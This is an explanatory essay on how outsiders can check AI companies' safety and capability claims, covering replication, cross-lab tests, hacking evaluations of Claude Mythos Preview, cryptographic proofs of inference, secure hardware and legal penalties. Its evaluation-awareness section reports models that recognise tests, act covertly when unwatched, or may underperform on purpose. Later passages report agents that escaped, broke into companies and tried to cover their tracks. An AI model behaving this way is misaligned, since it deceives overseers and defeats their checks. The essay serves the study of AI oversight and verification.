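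The value of such a check is easy to calculate. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks an ability, tests it, and finds nothing. If the setup would reveal the ability with probability *s* when it is there, the chance that the model has it anyway is

(1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a setup that would find the ability half the time finds nothing, that chance falls only to 33%. If the setup would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. However, the estimate of *s*, the probability that the setup finds an ability the model has, may be too high, because a planted skill may be easier to find than one the model picked up by itself.

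Another reply to Collins is to use independent methods. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells through several microscopes that work on different physical principles. It would be a preposterous coincidence if all of them produced the same false image. Independent methods also help in testing AI, since a faulty grader in one test doesn't affect another.

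The encyclopedia entry acknowledges that these methods do not guarantee a correct result. Collins and Evans still hold in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that scientists need more than the evidence itself to agree on whether a replication has succeeded. But the dispute over sapphire ended when the two sides worked together in one room. If an AI model is secret, the company decides whether outsiders can work with its staff in this way.

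### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. They looked mainly for bad behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, but the exercise shows how much a result can change when another team does the testing.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models and warned readers not to expect exact comparisons. On questions meant to reveal whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Ranking the models by false statements alone would have produced a different order from ranking them by correct answers.

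In a test of whether users could trick the models into giving forbidden help, the Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the difference came from the automatic grader, which tended to count tactful refusals as failures. This error lowered the Claude models' scores more than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also ran each model 100 times through each of 13 simulated situations that could lead it to deceive people. On average, the two companies' models performed almost the same. But OpenAI had designed nearly all the situations to catch its own smaller models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

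Anthropic's half of the exercise had the opposite bias. According to a summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the results, and most of its tests used a format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Still, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects, which OpenAI said matched its own findings. This agreement is fairly strong evidence about o3, because a rival reached the same conclusion using tests that were, if anything, unfair to o3. Anthropic also found its own models far less willing to help with simulated misuse than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but the possible bias makes this result harder to judge.

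Since the models in the joint tests were already public, other researchers could check many of the findings. Rivals would be useful testers of unreleased models too, because they have the necessary skill and little reason to judge them too favorably. But they also have the most to gain from seeing a competitor's secrets. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, though both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests.

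### The claims about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was too dangerous to release widely. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Most outsiders could not try the model, and they argued about whether it was much better than older ones.

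The British government's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Mythos Preview and ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also let it attack a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network that included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

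These results supported Anthropic's general claim on tests that Anthropic had not designed. They did not show that the model could break into a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Isaac Evans, the head of the security firm Semgrep, similarly called the model "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), but thought governments had reacted more strongly than the evidence justified.

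OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the institute's simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). This made Anthropic's results easier to believe, because another company's model could do nearly the same thing, but it also made Mythos Preview look less exceptional.

The comparison changed again in May. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports the institute's results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The institute now gave GPT-5.5's result on the first network as 3 of 10. Someone who knew only the name Mythos Preview, and not that the version had changed, might have thought that the April test had failed to replicate.

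Ten attempts each are too few to prove that the newer version was better than the older one at attacking the first network. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, luck alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on the second network is further evidence that it is better.

The institute also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. It got a similar figure, 4.2 months, using METR's separate set of software tasks. This is the kind of agreement between methods that Hacking had in mind, although the two sets of tasks require related skills. By May, the institute's tasks had become too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest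 every time, even with a low limit on computing, so repeating them could not show how much better the model was.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities. To measure exploitation, the group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

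Epoch AI also explained why some people had found the two models about equal. Some early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

The review is good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws because so many different tests showed one. But Epoch AI mostly compiled results from others, including scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported on their own tests, so it could not correct mistakes in how the companies had run those tests.

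The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might also have found many more flaws with that much spent on running them. The startup AISLE said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

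Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. This is a disputed negative result of the kind Collins described. The model may have been no better at finding flaws, or the earlier tools may have left almost none to find. Someone could settle the question by adding known flaws to a private copy of the code and counting how many Mythos Preview and the earlier tools each found on the same budget.

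Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Anthropic had described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the public evidence confirmed only the leap in exploiting them.

### A model that recognises the test

An AI model may notice that it is being tested and act differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that during a test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter users over politics, the model replied, "I think you're testing me". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that researchers from Apollo Research and a training programme called MATS used 1,000 transcripts to check how well models could tell tests from real use,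 and found them surprisingly good at it.

Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test affects how models behave. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes two experiments. A model behaved covertly more often when researchers removed the passages in which it reasoned that it was in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages.

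A long series of good results may therefore mean little. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a programming model that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned model would misbehave in 1% of all tasks, it would pass 1,000 tests in a row with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and only a misaligned model would ever fail a test, with a 1% chance each time. After 1,000 clean results, the chance that the model is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model can always recognise a test and misbehaves only in real use, it will pass every time, and the chance stays at 50%. If it recognises all but ten of the tests, it has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of passing them all, and a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment only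 from 50% to 47%. Kovařík and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the pollution.

The same problem affects tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test may fail on purpose. But it can't fake a working attack, so evaluation awareness is a much greater threat to claims that a model lacks an ability than to claims that it has one.

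*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports how the user's apparent identity changes a model's behaviour. This is the Transluce study that raised doubts about evaluators who all use company accounts. The researchers ran Claude in Anthropic's programming tool, which shows the model the user's email address, and added a short note with the user's name and job. They used 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans.

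With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would. It rated its chance of solving hard problems 1.5 points lower and gave slightly harsher grades. Some individual effects were larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own actions and 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

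Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed most of this. Some older models often mentioned who they were talking to. The Chinese model GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

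The study did not measure dangerous abilities. Claude estimated its chance of solving hard problems but did not attempt them, so nobody knows whether its actual scores would have changed. But the results are a reason to be cautious when repeated tests agree. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time in ordinary use and 20% of the time when it recognises professional testers. If ten teams that it recognises each run the task 100 times, their combined result will be close to 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The teams will agree with one another and still underestimate how often the model succeeds in ordinary use.

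Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo thinks auditors need to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect an audit. Steinhardt objects that auditors can't anticipate new problems by sampling real conversations. Comparing a model's scores on an evaluator's account and an ordinary customer's would help, but even if the scores matched, the model could still be responding to some other clue, and it is hard to guess which clues to vary. When Zhong and colleagues repeated their study on another model, GLM-5.2, AI safety researchers again produced most of the largest changes, but Askell ranked only 45th.

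## Cryptographic and hardware proofs

Anyone who repeats a test on a company's own servers has to take the company's word for which model is answering. Cryptographic and hardware methods can replace some of that trust with a check that an outsider can run on an ordinary computer. A company could use them to show that it ran a test as described and on the model it named. They would also make it harder for the company to leave results out, but they don't show that the test was a good one.

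### Publishing a fingerprint first

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a very different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work out a file's contents from its hash.

A company can use hashes to commit itself before a dangerous-capability evaluation:

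1. It writes a test plan that states the tasks, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and which scores would change its conclusion. It adds a long random number at the end, because otherwise a reader could guess at a short plan and hash each guess until one matched.
2. It publishes the hash of the plan and the hash of the model's weights in a public log that other people copy, so that it can't change the entry later.
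3. It runs the test.
4. It publishes the plan and the random number, or shows them to a government institute if the plan is too dangerous to print. Whoever receives the plan hashes it and compares the result with the log.

This works much like registering a medical trial, except that the company can keep the plan secret until the test is over. An inspector who later sees the weights in a secure room can hash them too and confirm they belong to the model in the log.

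A dishonest company could commit to twenty test plans and reveal only the one that produced a reassuring result. If the log lists every commitment under the company's name, readers can at least ask about the other nineteen. But the log doesn't show that the company ran the test, so the company could publish an honest plan and make up the scores.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and needs no back-and-forth between the parties. Here the statement is that the model with a certain hash gives a certain output for a certain input. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that can prove this for many kinds of model.

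The company first converts the model into a long list of simple arithmetic steps, each of which must satisfy an equation. This produces a large proving key for the company and a small verification key for everyone else. The company then runs the model on the test questions as usual and computes a proof for each answer, using the weights as a secret input. Anyone with the verification key can check the proofs, confirm that the same hash appears in all of them, and add up the score.

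A short proof can cover millions of steps because of a fact about polynomials. In simplified form, the company encodes the steps as two polynomials that are equal only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The company commits to its polynomials before it learns which point it will have to compare, and a random choice among *p* points then fixes that point. A false calculation therefore passes with a probability of at most

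*d* / *p*.

If *d* is a billion and *p* is about 10⁷⁶, the chance is about 1 in 10⁶⁷.

Generating the proofs took a great deal of computation in 2024. The largest language model South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion. Proving a single token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte proving key. Proving 1,000 tokens one after another would have taken 32 days, though several computers could have shared the work. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

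South and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the burden of producing proofs. A company can give its answer at once and supply the proof later, and users can ask for proofs of only some answers, chosen at random or because they look suspicious. South and colleagues also describe how to combine many proofs into one that reveals only the final score. A company could use this to prove its model's score on a biological weapons test without publishing the answers.

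As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described zero-knowledge checks of language models as thousands of times slower than running the models.

### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a much faster prototype that its staff built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the aim, which is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. A user could then detect whether a reseller had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the reply.

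The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

| Step | Time | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The provider commits to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes | 6.5 MB, good for about 16 million requests |
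| It proves a request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip | 18.8 MB |
| Anyone checks that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads | – |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve still uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, which is too much for every customer's conversation but may be practical for a capability test.

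The UK's AI Security Institute has let models use up to 100 million tokens in its hacking exercises. At FlashProve's reported speed, one H100 could prove that many tokens in about 11 days, and a company with thousands of H100s could do it in minutes. The proofs would fill 1.8 terabytes, and one ordinary computer would need 19 days to check them. These estimates are probably too low, because a model in a long exercise has to handle much longer prompts than the 1,024-token requests they are based on.

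Outsiders also have to trust the proof software. Anthropic's model Claude helped write it, so the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Pogorelec explains that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may still differ, and that people have to compare them by hand. They can because the code is public. In August, the start-up Attestable had announced fast proofs for a model with 31 billion parameters, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that nobody outside could re-run its benchmarks or review the proofs' security.

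Outside evaluators could use FlashProve to check whether the model they tested is the one customers get. If the company changed the weights after the test, the model's replies would no longer match the old commitment. But the proof covers only the model, not the filters around it, and it can't show how much a changed version differs from the original.

Such a proof also covers only the model's reply to a given prompt. In a hacking test, each new prompt contains whatever the model's tools returned at the previous step. If the company inserted false error messages, the model would fail the test, but every proof would still be valid. To rule this out, outsiders also need evidence about the tools and the scoring program.

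### Processors that vouch for a program

A secure processor can supply that evidence for any program it runs. It keeps the program and its data in encrypted memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip also holds a secret key from its maker. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with this key, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the maker's public key and compare the hash with that of the published program.

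Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such processors to let a company and an auditor run a test together without trusting each other:

1. The secure processor starts a public program and attests to it, along with a fresh encryption key.
2. The company checks the attestation, encrypts its model with that key and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the scoring code. Neither can see what the other sent.
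3. The processor runs the test and releases only the total score, with an attestation that includes the hashes of the model, the test and the data.
4. The attestation goes into a public log. When customers use the model later, they can get an attestation that their answer came from the model with that score.

Because the company never sees the questions, it can't train the model to answer them. The auditor could also include secret material in the questions. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a similar arrangement for tests that contain classified data.

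Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's secure processors and ran Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. To fit the model into memory, they had to store its weights less precisely. This version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full-precision version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%. In a test for dangerous abilities, a loss like that would make the attested score understate what the full-precision model can do.

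They expect graphics chips with security features to bring the overhead down to about five times. Such chips exist, but *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that they are typically not practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and that secure processors offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks. The limited physical protection is a serious weakness here because the company under examination may own the building where the chips are.

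Running the same test on chips from different makers would make a forged result less likely but a leak of the model more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of two systems, independently. Forging the result would require breaking both, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. But breaking either one is enough to steal the model, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

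A secure chip also does not protect everything connected to it. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the routing service OpenRouter cut off three AI providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs models only on secure hardware. Three providers are a tiny sample, and the fault may have been in other software.

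### Checking a sample

Outsiders don't have to check every result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify international agreements suggests that data centres log what their chips do and that inspectors re-run part of the logged work on hardware both sides trust. Re-running a calculation takes far less computation than producing a cryptographic proof of it. However, comparing the results is difficult because the same model can give slightly different outputs from the same input, for example because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order. Researchers have built prototypes that handle these differences.

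The company must commit to all its results, for instance by publishing a hash of every transcript, before someone else randomly picks which ones to check. If the company knew the choice beforehand, it could falsify the rest.

Suppose the company falsified 2% of its reported results. Each random check then has a 98% chance of landing on a genuine one. The chance that 150 checks catch at least one false result is

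1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

The same 150 checks are enough whether the company reported 10,000 results or a million. If each result were a single 1,024-token request, the company could prove all 150 with FlashProve in 23 minutes on one chip, and an outsider could check the proofs in 43 minutes.

Sampling works much less well when one result matters more than the others. If a model broke into a system once in 10,000 attempts and the company recorded that attempt as a failure, checking 150 attempts at random would have only a 1.5% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require checking 9,500. Random checks are therefore poor protection against a false claim that a model never succeeded, though they work well for average scores.

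### Valid proofs of bad tests

South and colleagues acknowledge that an attested result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof could settle what a model scored on Anthropic's DNA-screening test, but it would not resolve the company's own doubts about what a high score means.

A proof can also be valid when the test used weak elicitation. A proof could have confirmed GPT-4 Turbo's early 5% score on memory flaws, although the model did far better once another team gave it better tools. If a model fails on purpose, the proof is still valid because the calculation really did give the wrong answer. A company could also make 100 attempts and prove only the 50 failures. Committing to a test plan beforehand can prevent this selective reporting if the plan fixes the number of attempts and lets an outsider choose the random numbers the model uses to pick its words.

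A proof about one model also cannot show whether the company has a stronger one. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that proofs and sampled re-runs need to be combined with ways to account for undeclared computing. Inspectors could count chips or measure a data centre's power use. Power readings are too coarse to identify a particular model, but they could show that the data centre uses more electricity than the declared work explains.

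Finally, experts would still have to interpret the scores. A proof could confirm how many questions about biological weapons Astra answered correctly, but it couldn't establish whether OpenAI had set its warning score at the right level or how refusals should be counted.

### Rival governments and chip makers

Governments have reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on witnesses, because each may suspect the other's witnesses of lying. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), which gives the board's view and not necessarily the UN's, warns of an "AI arms race" and argues that trusted ways to check claims about advanced AI could reduce the tension while protecting secrets. The brief compares human audits, safeguards in software and hardware, and checks on computing power, and considers the last among the most promising. *The Annual AI Governance Report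 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, likens such checks to those in arms control and climate agreements.

Zero-knowledge proofs reduce how much outsiders have to trust an AI company. Someone who checks one can rely on mathematics and code that any competent person can inspect, rather than on the staff's word about which model answered. Supporters make the same claim for cryptographic and hardware methods in general, though critics can reply that these methods only shift trust to chip makers and to whoever wrote the test.

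The critics have a better case against secure processors. The handful of firms that make them have interests of their own. Amazon, for instance, is a major investor in Anthropic. A chip maker caught forging an attestation would lose the confidence of banks and other customers, so a journalist or an ordinary buyer has good reason to rely on one. A government that fears a rival state has secretly altered the chips needs more assurance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including whistleblower protections as well as technical devices.

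Even with these methods, outsiders still have to trust whoever wrote the test, and they may forget this when a result is labeled "cryptographically verified." Combining the methods with human review would help. Evaluators could write the test and try to draw out the model's abilities, while a proof ties their result to a particular model. A government that trusts neither the company nor the chip makers could check that proof on a computer it had built itself.

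## Incentives, penalties and legal duties

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced a score, but not whether a company believes the conclusion it draws from that score. Outsiders who can't check that conclusion can still ask what the company would lose if it were false.

### How a penalty changes belief

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model poses a low risk. The company then announces that the risk is low. It would say so 90% of the time if this were true, but also 60% of the time if it were false, because it wants to sell the model. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the claim is true is now

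(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%.

The announcement has raised the outsider's belief by only nine points. Now suppose a heavy penalty makes companies much more careful, so that they make the claim only 10% of the time when it is false. The same announcement then raises belief to

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

The claim is more believable because a company with a dangerous model would probably have kept quiet.

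A penalty for lying doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If companies sincerely believe two-thirds of their false claims, stopping every lie would cut the 60% only to 40% and raise belief only to 49%. Anthropic's February error about its filters may have been an honest mistake. To prevent such mistakes, a penalty has to cover careless statements as well as lies.

### Warnings that advertise

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that was unusually fluent for its time, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of using fear to attract attention. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so the delay cost it little. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company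 in July 2019. There is no evidence that the warning attracted the investment, but a reputation for powerful technology helps a company raise funds.

OpenAI released the model in stages partly to find out what people would do with it, so its worry could have been sincere even though no misuse followed. But outsiders had little reason to treat the warning as strong evidence of danger.

*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, by the blogger cablepull, makes a similar complaint about the warnings of 2026. AI companies announce extraordinary dangers while controlling the evidence and the timing, so the public "gets a warning, but not a neutral test". People may then stop listening before a real emergency. The essay proposes that public laboratories be ready to screen a model within days of such a claim. It offers no evidence that the public has stopped listening, but a quick outside test would make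 the company's motive matter less.

A warning is more believable when the company issuing it gives something up. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, and OpenAI paused training in September after another model escaped. Both companies gave up more than they would have by only issuing a press release, though outsiders can't easily tell how much. A company short of computing power may lose little by delaying a model it could not have offered to everyone, and restricted access can make a product more desirable. A warning can also be true even if it serves as advertising. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview without having to determine the company's motives.

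Companies often say that a model is so capable that it needs special safeguards, and that the safeguards work. This claim does little harm to their business, because customers are impressed by the capability and the assurance about safeguards lets them buy the model. It therefore deserves less credit than a warning that prevents a sale.

A company that concludes that its model is too risky may have to delay a release or explain itself to investors. When the evidence is ambiguous, staff can avoid this without lying by choosing the more comfortable interpretation. A disaster after a false reassurance would hurt the company far more than a fine would, which gives it some reason to be careful. But disasters are rare, and a false reassurance that leads to no visible harm may never be discovered.

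### Admissions

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they can admit one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The same reasoning supports believing companies when they disclose their own failures.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three companies. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures "only because the companies involved chose to tell us".

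This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and announced an attack by an AI agent before OpenAI said the agent was its own. OpenAI may have expected the truth to come out anyway, in which case it had less to lose by admitting it. Anthropic's admission is more impressive because nobody had detected its break-ins when they happened.

An admission can also contain an excuse. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both companies said their models had been running without safeguards they use on public versions. This makes the public versions sound safer, but it also supports a criticism by Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI, who told reporters that companies' published tests may not represent how they use their models internally. OpenAI's report also showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were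 doing, which is a more convincing admission because it does not excuse the company.

When a company admits to an incident, outsiders can be fairly confident that it happened, but they cannot infer how many other incidents there were, because the company chose what to search and what to publish.

### What the law now requires

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that attach penalties to some of these claims. The state laws apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and place the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

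| Law | In force | Main duties or powers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar documents; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
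| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar documents; a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents, test general-purpose models and restrict their sale | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

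The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses false claims most directly, by forbidding a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. The ban exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so a company can still break the law by making a careless claim it sincerely believes.

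California lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. But they have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator who later obtains the full text could discover that a company used redaction to hide an embarrassing result.

The state fines are small. A California Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million during discussion of the bill. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Suppose a false reassurance would earn a company an extra $50 million, and officials have a 10% chance of discovering it. A fine of $1 million has an expected cost of only $100,000. Under the European maximum, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million,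 an expected cost of $60 million at the same 10% chance. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the cost everywhere, but a state fine alone would hardly be enough to reduce the 60% in the earlier example to 10%.

California's duty to report incidents also has a large gap. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require death or injury, and the models that escaped in 2026 mostly stole or damaged data. One kind requires no physical harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify. Sam Manning, also of GovAI, told reporters that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the record of their reasoning.

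The public will not see these reports, which go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. However, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. New York's definitions are similar, but Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new oversight office can add reporting requirements.

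Illinois is the first state to require audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. But the company still hires its own auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old rules. The summary may also leave out the evidence outsiders most need.

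The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on an auditor chosen by the company. It can fine a company for refusing access or for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which may put some internal models outside the Commission's powers.

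### Subpoenas and a share offering

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, asking for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators can use these to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

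A company that answers such a demand must swear that it has handed over all the documents the FTC required. The oath helps rule out omissions, which a voluntary auditor can hardly do. A false oath is a crime, so the company risks much more by hiding a record from the FTC than by leaving it out of a system card.

Consumer law is a limited check on safety claims. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, though it can obtain an order and fine the company for breaking it. Lawyers might also struggle to show that a technical report on biological weapons misled ordinary customers. Claims about a chatbot's everyday safety are easier to challenge. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

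Securities law can also penalize false claims. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. If an S-1 contains a materially false statement or omission, investors who lose money can sue, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and a deliberate lie can be a crime. The statute that protects many corporate forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, although courts may still excuse a forecast that came with clear warnings.

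But companies risk more by hiding bad news in an S-1 than by exaggerating it, so their lawyers include warnings freely. Anthropic's filing also warns that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change its models. Such warnings protect the company against lawsuits, so readers learn little from them. The statement about the threshold is somewhat more informative because it has consequences under Anthropic's own safety policy. But Anthropic based that statement on what it expected from future models, so the filing does not confirm METR's estimate that progress had already doubled.

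### Bills in Congress and an industry regulator

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

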